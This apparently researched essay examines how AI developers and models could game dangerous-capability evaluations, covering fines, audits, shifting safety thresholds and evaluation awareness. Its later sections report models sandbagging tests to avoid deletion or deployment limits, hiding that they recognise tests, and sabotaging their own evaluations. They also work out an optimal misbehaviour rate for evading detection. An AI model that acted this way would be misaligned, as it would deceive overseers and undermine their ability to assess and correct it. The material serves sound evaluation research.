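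An auditor can use weak evidence to choose which models to inspect. In a hypothetical example, a behavioural test flags half of the suppressed models and 20% of the honest ones, and the auditor then inspects the training records of every flagged model. If the inspection confirms suppression in 80% of the flagged suppressed models and wrongly confirms it in 2% of the flagged honest ones, q is 40% and r is 0.4%. The deterrent fine is then $75 million, and an honest developer expects to lose only $0.3 million. The inspection matters because it reduces r from 20% to 0.4% while reducing q only from 50% to 40%.

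### The best test when faking has a price

*Test Design under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022) studies how to design a test when the evaluator expects faking. In one example, a regulator wants to approve only products that meet a standard, while a manufacturer wants approval in every case and can covertly falsify what goes into the test. Falsifying costs more the further the faked result is from the truth, and the cost can include expected fines.

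When falsification is expensive, the best test is the evaluator's existing rule, a cut-off just strict enough to deter the makers of all non-compliant products from faking a pass. Makers of compliant products then falsify to get approved. Perez-Richet and Skreta call this "productive falsification" because it corrects the test's errors, and they prove that the best test has to induce it. This is hard to reconcile with fines, because an evaluator that sets the cut-off at 45 needs the developers of safe models to suppress their models' scores, and an auditor would then fine them for doing so.

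At intermediate costs, the best test replaces the cut-off with a chance of passing that falls as the score rises. Suppose passing is worth $30 million to a developer and lowering a score costs $0.4 million per point. Any cut-off that a model can meet would then pass every model that started below 75, because lowering its score even to 0 would cost less than $30 million. Under the sliding test, a model that scores 0 always passes, and each point above 0 lowers the chance by one seventy-fifth. A model left at 60 therefore passes 20% of the time, which is worth an average of $6 million to its developer. Lowering its score to 0 would cost $24 million and guarantee the $30 million, which also leaves $6 million, so the developer has no incentive to do it. If dangerous models are spread evenly between 60 and 75, they pass 10% of the time on average under this test, instead of always.

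Safe models are still certain to pass if their developers lower them to 0. Those developers are indifferent too, and the theory assumes they do what the regulator prefers.

An evaluator may not want to release a fifth of the models that are right at the danger level. The theory assumes that the harm from a wrong approval starts at zero and grows with the distance from the standard. This assumption fits a car that pollutes slightly too much better than it fits a model that can help someone start an epidemic, and the difference is large.

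When falsification is even cheaper, and dangerous products are common enough that the regulator would reject every product if it had no test, the best test also fails some compliant products at random. When falsification costs nothing, no test is informative.

That last result changes if the regulator can detect falsification. Perez-Richet and Skreta suppose that the regulator learns how often a manufacturer falsifies, but not which results are false. If the regulator can commit in advance to rejecting any manufacturer that falsifies at all, it makes no mistakes. Without that commitment, it can still use a test with three grades. Suppose a quarter of models are safe, falsification is free, and a wrong approval does as much harm as a right one does good.

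- Safe models get the top grade two-thirds of the time and the middle grade one-third of the time.
- Dangerous models get the middle grade one-ninth of the time and the bottom grade otherwise.

With no faking, safe and dangerous models are equally common in the middle grade, so the regulator is barely willing to approve models in that grade. Any faking adds dangerous models to it, so the regulator stops approving them and the manufacturer loses approval for a sixth of all its models. The most it can gain by passing off dangerous models as safe, before the regulator stops approving the top grade too, is also a sixth. The manufacturer therefore has no reason to fake, and the regulator gets two-thirds of the benefit of a perfect test. The best test uses a continuous range of grades and guarantees at least half the benefit of a perfect test, however easy faking is.

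An auditor who knows a company's general training practices might therefore make a test useful even without catching any suppressed models. But the regulator must be able to trust what it learns about those practices.

### Volkswagen

Car makers have already gamed high-stakes tests. Volkswagen's software could recognise a laboratory emissions test because the car runs on rollers through a fixed, public pattern of speeds and the steering wheel hardly moves.

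The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, had commissioned West Virginia University to make the road measurements. The researchers drove three diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments on board. Two were Volkswagens, one of which emitted up to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. The third, a BMW, mostly complied.

Road tests published in 2014 showed that Volkswagen diesels emitted more on the road than in the laboratory, but this gap didn't prove that anyone had cheated. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars to fix them. California's regulator tested the repaired cars and found that the gap remained. Volkswagen admitted in September 2015 that it had used software to cheat the laboratory tests, but only because American regulators had refused to approve its diesels for the next model year.

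In 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing goods using false statements. It paid $2.8 billion in criminal penalties and $1.5 billion in civil penalties, a total of about $7,300 for each of some 590,000 cars sold in the United States. Under an earlier settlement, it agreed to spend up to $14.7 billion to buy back cars and repair environmental damage. Courts sent two employees to prison.

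If cheating had saved Volkswagen $500 a car, a 7% chance of paying those penalties would have been enough to deter it. Either its managers thought detection was less likely than that, or the people who made the decision didn't expect to pay the penalties themselves. A large P doesn't deter a developer who believes q is close to zero.

Regulators responded by routinely comparing laboratory results with road results. For AI, comparing results in testing with results in use catches a model that behaves differently when tested. But it misses a capability that a developer has suppressed everywhere, because the model then performs as poorly in use as in testing.

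### Defeat devices without a culprit

American and European law calls software like Volkswagen's a defeat device. Ferrara carries the concept over to AI and defines it by three conditions:

1. Some feature of the input distinguishes a test from ordinary use.
2. The model behaves differently depending on that feature, and neither the model nor its operator discloses this.
3. The difference gives the model a better result on the test's stated criterion.

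A low score is the better result on a dangerous-capability test. If a model hides its virology knowledge until the user enters a password, and customers get the password but evaluators don't, the model meets all three conditions. A model that openly refuses virology questions does not meet the second condition.

The definition is useful because an investigator can check by experiment whether it is met, without knowing anyone's motives. But it leaves out suppression that applies everywhere, which has no trigger and is the simplest way to pass. A law that banned only defeat devices would still allow this kind of suppression.

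Ferrara also proposes a way to find such devices. The tester keeps the task the same and varies one kind of cue at a time, such as the question's format, the user's apparent identity or signs of monitoring. If the answers change sharply with one kind of cue, the trigger probably lies there. The method needs only ordinary access to the model, but nobody had tried it when Ferrara proposed it. It would miss a trigger that depends on a kind of cue the tester didn't vary, and it would struggle to find a password, since varying a question's format is unlikely to produce the right string by chance.

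Assigning blame is a harder problem. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software that detected emissions tests, but Ferrara classifies 19 of 30 documented AI cases as emergent, meaning that the behaviour arose in training without anyone installing it. He chose cases that fit the definition, so the count is weak evidence of how common emergent or installed behaviour is. He argues that a model can learn to recognise tests because training rewards whatever does well on them. Others dispute how far the best-known experiments support this, because the prompts in those experiments told the models about their training.

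Evidence of a defeat device is therefore not evidence of intent. One option, taken from emissions law, is strict liability, under which the manufacturer pays whether or not it meant to cheat. Strict liability for AI would give developers a reason to search their own models for hidden behaviour. But some developers would be fined for behaviour they did nothing to cause, and a fine can't deter them from something they didn't choose to do. Requiring proof of intent would spare these developers but lower q, because the prosecutor would need documents or witnesses as well as a suspicious score. Ferrara leaves open who should be held responsible for emergent devices.

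### What the law can impose

Three existing laws carry penalties that could apply to a developer that games its evaluations. None makes training a model to score low an offence in itself, so a case would have to rely on a related duty, such as the duty not to mislead.

Article 101 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for intentional or negligent breaches. These include giving the Commission misleading information and refusing it access to the model.

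California's SB 53 allows civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can seek. Violations include a company breaking its own published safety framework or making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, though the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, originally set maximum fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The version agreed when the governor signed it cut the maximums to $1 million and $3 million.

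The table applies these maximums to the running example, for a company with a turnover of $20 billion and a single violation.

| Law | Largest fine | Shift if detection is certain | Detection needed to remove the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 15 points | – |
| SB 53 | $1 million | 14.5 points | Impossible |
| RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | 14.5 points | Impossible |
| RAISE Act, later violation | $3 million | 13.5 points | Impossible |
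| EU AI Act | $600 million | 0 | 5% |

The American fines barely change the developer's calculation, even if the developer is sure to be caught. A prosecutor might count several violations, but 30 violations at $1 million each would be needed to cancel the gain from passing. These laws may do more by raising q than by raising P. SB 53, for example, protects certain employees who report serious dangers, and a developer would need staff to suppress a capability, who would then know about it.

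A large company's real gain could be far higher than $30 million, the invented figure against which the EU fine looks ample. The largest fine, 3% of annual turnover, equals about 11 days' revenue. Suppose a new model would raise a company's revenue by 10%, and failing the test would delay the model. Ignoring running costs, the largest fine would equal the revenue lost in about 110 days of delay. With a 10% chance of detection, the expected fine would equal the revenue lost in only about 11 days of delay, which is less than the two weeks for which OpenAI paused one kind of training.

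The Commission can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the European market. As with Volkswagen's diesels, these measures may worry a developer more than the fine.

### Reading the training records

A developer that suppresses a capability in a finished model has to run a training job, which normally leaves a dataset, a log and an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the model). An auditor who scores the checkpoints in order can see when the virology score fell and by how much. The auditor then knows the original score, x in the formula, which the evaluator otherwise never sees. The dataset may also show the developer's intent, because a thousand wrong answers to virology questions are hard to explain innocently, unlike the polite refusals used in ordinary safety training.

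Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) similarly argues for testing more than the finished model. Outside evaluators have often seen only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo, which tests models for deception, argues that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

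Outsiders have recently begun to get this kind of access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR was receiving "employee-like access". Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company cannot veto the six-member team's conclusions, but it can require the team to redact some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

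METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said this was to avoid helping competitors. As a result, readers can't check much of the reasoning. That may be acceptable for public reassurance, but a regulator that wants to impose a fine needs the evidence itself.

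In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the assessors may see checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring records, and talk to the staff responsible, depending on the assessment. An audit for suppression would need these records, but the first assessments are instead meant to find out whether models misbehave during training and internal use and whether safeguards would detect it.

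The scope of an audit also affects q. METR's first assessment covers OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Suppression takes so little training that a developer could do it afterwards in a small job, which an inspection of the largest run would miss. If an auditor would recognise 80% of the suppression it saw but inspects a random quarter of training jobs, q is 20%. If the developer knows in advance which jobs the auditor will inspect, q is close to zero for the others.

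Assessors' time is also limited. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's alignment tests. A developer could behave well only until the assessors left. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment instead, with detailed reports at least every quarter and clear ways to escalate a serious finding.

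Apollo's terms can make it hard to turn a discovery into public evidence. Its team can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally attests to it or the team can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so. OpenAI can request redactions to protect confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but says it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) likewise describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the promise.

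Independence is another difficulty. Anthropic says its evaluators should hold no equity in the company, but it pays the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. An evaluator that depends on a developer for its next contract has a reason to overlook a suspicious checkpoint, which again lowers q.

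Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators work by verifying or refuting specific safety claims. Apollo has deceptive models in mind, but evaluators could also use the method to check whether developers have suppressed a capability. A company could state that it had not trained its model in a way that lowered the score on a dangerous-capability test but left the capability easy to restore. Evaluators with the checkpoints could test that claim directly. If it proved false, California could treat it as a misleading statement and fine the company up to $1 million.

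## Who sets the rule and who responds to it

Strategic classification assumes that an evaluator commits to a rule before the developer responds. That is a problem for AI because companies mostly set their own danger levels, run the tests and can revise both, whereas governments set the emissions limits that Volkswagen cheated on. Strategic classification also assumes that the evaluator can learn from a large population of cases and that only the developer acts strategically, both of which are doubtful for AI.

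### Rules that their authors can revise

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, came fairly close to a commitment because it named evaluations in advance. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced them with a general requirement to argue that a model was far enough from the danger level. Its most accurate tests were changing too often for the board to approve each one beforehand, and the company thought fixed tests might miss new risks or be stricter than the danger warranted. It also dropped its sixfold safety buffer because evaluators could not yet say confidently how large a buffer should be.

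Anthropic (2026) records lapses in its public log of changes to the policy. In the first year, some evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques, and staff had not designed the evaluations in one field to establish the buffer the policy called for. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a danger level from its policy soon after a close decision about whether a model had reached it. The level covered models that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. On 10 February, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this level, but added that ruling it out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy kept only a much higher level, which GovAI describes as the ability to compress two years of AI progress into one year. Anthropic revised the definition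 of the higher level in April and again in July, when it wrote that the level had "proven difficult to operationalize".

The timing doesn't show that Anthropic moved the level to let a model through, and the company published a report on Opus 4.6's sabotage risks anyway. But a developer that can revise its own rule has a second way to get a model through. Raising the cut-off by 10 points lets through the same models as lowering their scores by 10, and requires no training. The company mainly risks its reputation, so the shift of G/k no longer limits how far above the original cut-off a passing model can be.

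Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision about a model's risks. They also propose policy changes, which the board approves after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body. Anthropic has to publish any change by the day it takes effect. The rule is therefore public, but it isn't binding in the sense the theorem requires.

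### The zone of ambiguity

Even a company that means to keep its word may not know where the danger level lies on its tests. When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0, it said that capability levels set in advance were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Some models had clearly come close to a danger level, but the company couldn't be sure whether they had reached it.

Its main example of this "zone of ambiguity" is biology. Anthropic's models now succeed at most of the tests that staff can run quickly, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but these results aren't strong evidence that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to learn more, but the evidence remained ambiguous, especially because such trials take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. In doubtful cases, the company has applied the stricter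 safeguards as a precaution.

The formula for the cut-off, s = D − G/k, requires a value for the danger level D. Suppose evaluators know only that D lies between 50 and 80. If the shift from gaming, G/k, is 15 points, the right cut-off could be anywhere from 35 to 65. An evaluator that wants to avoid false passes would have to choose 35, and would fail honest developers' models that score 35 or more, even if the true danger level were 80. In this example, uncertainty about the danger level moves the cut-off by up to 30 points, twice as far as gaming does.

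Version 3.4 of the policy, from July 2026, relies on strong arguments for safety instead of evaluations specified in advance, though Anthropic admits that companies may have very different ideas of what makes a good argument.

Other companies also leave room for judgement. OpenAI based its first announcement about Astra on expert assessments and on internal evaluations from the previous few days, and had reached its conclusion only the night before. A commentary on the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, points out that the framework doesn't discuss the details of the capability evaluations. A reader of the framework therefore couldn't have worked out in advance which scores would count. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes a process for updating and approving the framework itself. Google DeepMind's framework is more specific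 about alert thresholds, but the company may change one after a model has reached it.

### Fixed cut-offs or reasoned arguments

People who want companies to fix their cut-offs in advance expect those companies to behave badly under pressure. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says they want companies to bind themselves as tightly as possible because vaguer policies leave more room for motivated reasoning. Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0 at Anthropic, disagrees with the conclusion, but his own account partly supports the worry. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to pause or slow down if it declared that a model had reached one of the next danger levels. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that its models lacked the relevant capabilities, though he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable decisions.

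GovAI adds that Anthropic's promise to pause meant that releasing a model without adequate safeguards would do more damage to its reputation. An actual pause would also have been a credible sign that Anthropic took the risk seriously. GovAI doesn't expect the same public reaction to a report that calls the risk unacceptable and defends the release anyway.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, propose regulation that could include "red lines", capability thresholds set in advance at which development must stop. Developers would also have to publish and defend the assumptions behind their evaluations, such as the assumption that a model which fails a proxy task can't do the dangerous task either. If outside experts found the defence inadequate, development would stop even if the model had scored low on the evaluations.

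Karnofsky argues for more flexible policies because a commitment is only as good as the foresight of the people who wrote it. A bad commitment can tie a company to measures that do little for safety, and staff who find a rule unreasonable may follow its letter while ignoring its purpose. He also expects companies to report risks more honestly when an unwelcome conclusion doesn't automatically trigger a drastic penalty.

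In the formula, removing the pause lowers the gain from passing, so the company has less reason to game its own test. But the pause was also meant to protect the public from a dangerous model.

Anthropic says it would probably be best for third parties to decide whether developers' safety arguments are adequate. Its own policy requires an external review only if the Trust requests one, or if a report covers a model at the automated-research level and the public version leaves out information important for assessing the risk. Otherwise, in GovAI's words, the company is "grading its own homework". GovAI first reacted negatively to the new version of the policy, mainly because Anthropic had dropped the promise to pause. It came to view the new version more favourably, particularly because regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals make the company more transparent. It also prefers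 honesty about constraints to a promise the company wouldn't keep.

A fixed cut-off guards against a company changing its mind when the rule becomes burdensome, but it doesn't help if the cut-off was wrong from the start. A reasoned argument can correct that error, but if the company that wants to pass also judges the argument, it will still be tempted to weaken the rule.

### Which side adapts faster

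An evaluator that rarely changes its rule is in much the same position as one that has promised not to change it. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) showed in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* that the order of play depends on how often each side adapts.

They give the example of a spam filter. If the filter stays in place for months, spammers can adjust their emails until they get through, so the filter's owner leads and the spammers follow. If the owner instead retrains the filter every few hours and the spammers change their emails once a week, the spammers have to consider how the filter will react to what they send, so they lead and the owner follows. Under the paper's conditions, play settles on the outcome the slower side would choose as leader.

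If evaluators revise a capability test once a year and a developer revises its model every month, the developer gets about twelve attempts at each version of the test. The evaluator therefore moves first, as Hardt and colleagues assume, and should choose a cut-off with the developer's response in mind.

But finding the best cut-off by trial and error would take far too long. In Zrnic and colleagues' analysis, a slow decision-maker learns from the response to each new rule, and the bound on its average extra loss shrinks with the fourth root of the number of revisions, so halving it takes 16 times as many revisions. The paper's simulations ran for 50,000 rounds, whereas an evaluator that revises its test yearly gets only ten rounds in a decade.

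Following can also be better than leading, even for the decision-maker. In another of the paper's examples, people can inflate a measurement by up to a fixed amount, say 2 units, and the decision-maker uses the measurement to predict some quality of theirs.

- If the decision-maker leads, people inflate by the full 2 units. Gaming adds 0.4 to the decision-maker's error and raises people's predicted quality by 0.4.
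- If people lead, they stop at 1 unit, because any more would make the decision-maker discount the measurement too heavily. Gaming now adds only 0.25 to the error, and people's predicted quality rises by 0.5.

Both sides are better off, but an evaluator of dangerous capabilities can't easily copy this arrangement. Zrnic and colleagues have online platforms in mind, which have more computing power than their users and can choose how fast to move. In AI, the developer has that advantage over the evaluator. A false pass could also cause harm before the evaluator has time to react.

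A company that adjusts its own threshold after each assessment reverses the order of moves, because it sets the rule after building the model. But the company makes both moves, so it has no opponent whose reaction might restrain it.

### A weak rule for the wrong company

Many AI products involve two companies, one that builds a general model and a specialist that adapts it for a field such as medicine. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025), a minimum safety standard that applies only to the specialist can make the product less safe.

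The simplest version of the model treats safety as a number that starts at zero. The general developer raises it first, and the specialist can then raise it further. In the paper's numerical example, each company pays the square of the amount of safety it adds, and the product earns revenue equal to its final safety. The table assumes the two companies share the revenue equally.

| Minimum safety standard | Safety added by the general developer | Final safety | General developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
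|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.38 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| 0.50 for the general developer, 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Without a standard, each company adds 0.25 to safety. If the specialist must reach 0.49, the general developer can add nothing, and the specialist supplies the full 0.49 because it still makes a tiny profit. Safety falls slightly, from 0.50 to 0.49. By the same formulas, a standard of 0.38 lowers safety by almost a quarter, because the general developer still adds nothing and the specialist stops as soon as it complies.

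In the last row, safety doubles and both companies earn more. Each would like the other to promise this much investment, but without regulation the specialist would gain by breaking its promise once the general developer had invested. Laufer and colleagues therefore describe regulation as a commitment device. They also prove that, for any revenue split that gives both companies a share, some weak standard applied only to the specialist backfires.

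The equivalent mistake with a capability test would be to apply the cut-off only to a start-up that adapts a model for biology, and not to the model's original developer. The developer could then skip filtering its training data and leave the start-up to remove dangerous knowledge from the finished model, which costs far more than filtering.

The comparison has limits, because Laufer and colleagues assume safer products earn more, but customers may not pay extra for a model that lacks a dangerous capability. Their theorem also doesn't imply that lenient cut-offs backfire when they apply to the original developer.

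### Too few cases to learn from

A school has many applicants, and Hardt and colleagues assume it knows the correct decision for a sample of them. Their cautious guarantee needed about 400,000 examples. An evaluator of frontier models deals with perhaps a dozen developers and has hardly any models that everyone agrees are dangerous.

Even the labels are uncertain. When OpenAI first announced its findings about Astra, it said only that it could not rule out the Critical level for cybersecurity, and it relied partly on the kind of tests that an evaluator would want to check for accuracy. Karnofsky writes that more than nine months after introducing stricter safeguards, Anthropic still lacked compelling evidence that the biological risk was high.

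Barnett and Thiergart point out that evaluators could gain confidence in their forecasts by building a track record, but no such record exists. There may also be too few generations of models to establish one before models become dangerous.

Suppose an evaluator could obtain 20 models known to be dangerous, and all of them scored above the cut-off, so none passed. At 95% confidence, the true rate of false passes could still be as high as 14%. Showing that the rate was below 1% would take about 300 such models with no false passes. These figures assume that the cases are independent, but models from the same company share training data and methods.

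Researchers can create labelled examples of suppression, as Lee and colleagues did with Korean. These examples help show whether a test can detect a hidden capability, but they don't show how much knowledge of virology is dangerous.

The formula for the cut-off uses only the danger level, the gain from passing and the cost per point, so it doesn't require a population. But the evaluator needs one to estimate the danger level from past cases and to weigh false passes against false alarms. Without a population, the evaluator has to rely on experiments and expert judgement, which is where Anthropic's zone of ambiguity begins.

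There are so few developers that one AI company can also influence everybody's rules, unlike a family applying to a school, which can't change the admission rule by itself. Many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and GovAI worries that they will use Anthropic's latest revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

### When the model recognises the test

A model might underperform on a test even if no one trained it to. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, argue that evaluators should plan for this. They add that the model need not really understand or want anything, as long as it behaves as if it were reasoning strategically.

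In one of their examples, the documentation for a biology test said that a high score would prevent Claude 3.7's deployment. The model's written reasoning included a plan to answer some questions wrongly and stay below 50%, but later described the situation as probably a test of ethics. The model submitted the correct answers.

Joe O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a chemistry test in which OpenAI's o3 found a hidden note saying that developers would delete models that scored highly. The model worked out all the correct answers and then submitted answers that failed the test, although nobody had instructed it to preserve itself. Because the researchers had planted the note, the result shows that a model can behave this way, but not how often it would do so on an ordinary test.

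Models are also getting better at recognising tests. O'Brien cites UK AI Security Institute results for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026. It correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. An evaluator that relies on a model to disclose that it has recognised a test will therefore miss most cases, though recognising a test doesn't mean underperforming on it. OpenAI's 2025 *Updating our Preparedness Framework* listed sandbagging among the areas for which the company was still developing evaluations.

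Kovařík and colleagues analyse a company that runs a coding assistant through 1,000 tests. The company releases the assistant for 10,000 real tasks if it never catches the assistant writing insecure code. An assistant that misbehaved at random on 1% of tasks would have about a 1 in 23,000 chance of passing all the tests.

A model that could always tell tests from real use would behave well in every test and misbehave afterwards, so its clean record would not be evidence that it is safe in real use. Although a model can hide a skill during a capability test, a high score would still be informative because the model can't demonstrate a skill it lacks.

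Now suppose the tests look exactly like real use, so the model has to misbehave at the same rate p in both. It gets through N tests with probability (1 − p)^N. If it gains only from misbehaving after release, its best choice is the p that maximises

p(1 − p)^N,

which is p = 1/(N + 1). With 1,000 tests, the model has about a 37% chance of escaping detection, and would then write insecure code about ten times in real use. Doubling the number of tests barely changes the 37%, but it halves the insecure code that follows.

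Real tests lie somewhere in between, and running more of them may not help at all. Suppose some inputs contain an unmistakable clue about whether they come from a test or from real use, and the rest contain none. If real use is full of clues, an input without one suggests a test, so the model can behave well until a clue appears, and extra tests catch nothing. If tests are full of clues and real use has few, an input without one suggests real use. The model may then misbehave on those inputs, and tests without clues can catch it. Features of real use that no test reproduces are therefore especially dangerous.

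*Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, 2025) studies a simulated model that faces a cut-off on its total score. (A bandit problem involves choosing repeatedly between options with uncertain rewards.) The model takes 50 tests, and each answer scores between 0 and 90 points for how dangerous it is. The model favours dangerous answers, but the evaluator withdraws it if its total reaches the cut-off. Otherwise, the model gets a period of unsupervised use, and the longer that period, the more it gains by holding back during the tests.

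With a cut-off of 1,000 points, the simulated model gave its most dangerous answers for roughly the first five to ten tests and then gave safer ones. With a cut-off of 200, it switched to its safest answers sooner and stuck to them more consistently.

Dyer and colleagues then used the sequence of scores to distinguish sandbagging from a genuine lack of ability. This worked almost perfectly with a cut-off of 500 points but was almost useless with a cut-off of 100, even when the period of unsupervised use was fairly short. A lower cut-off can therefore protect against a developer that games the test while making a model's own sandbagging harder to detect. The evidence comes from a small simulation with no language model, in which the tester knew exactly how a sandbagging model would behave.

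### An honest developer with a strategic model

Suppose a developer wants an accurate score, but its model detects the test and underperforms. The cost per point no longer limits how far the score shifts, because wrong answers require no spending on data or computing power. If the model also has access to the cut-off, it can score just below 45 as easily as just below 60. Lowering the cut-off then fails to stop the dangerous model and makes it harder for honest developers' safe models to pass.

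The fourth premise, however, holds. Nobody has removed the capability, so the model is as dangerous as its original ability would suggest.

An honest developer can also give the evaluator the model's weights and earlier checkpoints, and help write correct demonstrations like those that restored hidden capabilities in the auditing game. But a fine can't deter the model, and reading the training records may be less useful than with a dishonest developer, because there may be no dataset of deliberately wrong answers to find.

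Publishing the rule lets an evaluator predict how developers will respond, but it becomes riskier because models learn from a large part of the internet and, as Kovařík and colleagues note, may recognise a published test. Dyer and colleagues suggest keeping the model unaware of how strict the test is. An evaluator that trusts neither the developer nor the model therefore has reasons both to announce the cut-off and to hide it.

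Models have also begun to help with their own evaluations. O'Brien reports that developers used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex to debug and assist with the systems that evaluated those same models, which would give a misaligned model a chance to sabotage the test. In its policy, Anthropic anticipates that AI systems may eventually do much of the research behind its risk assessments, and says developers should then carefully analyse whether AI systems could have manipulated the evidence.
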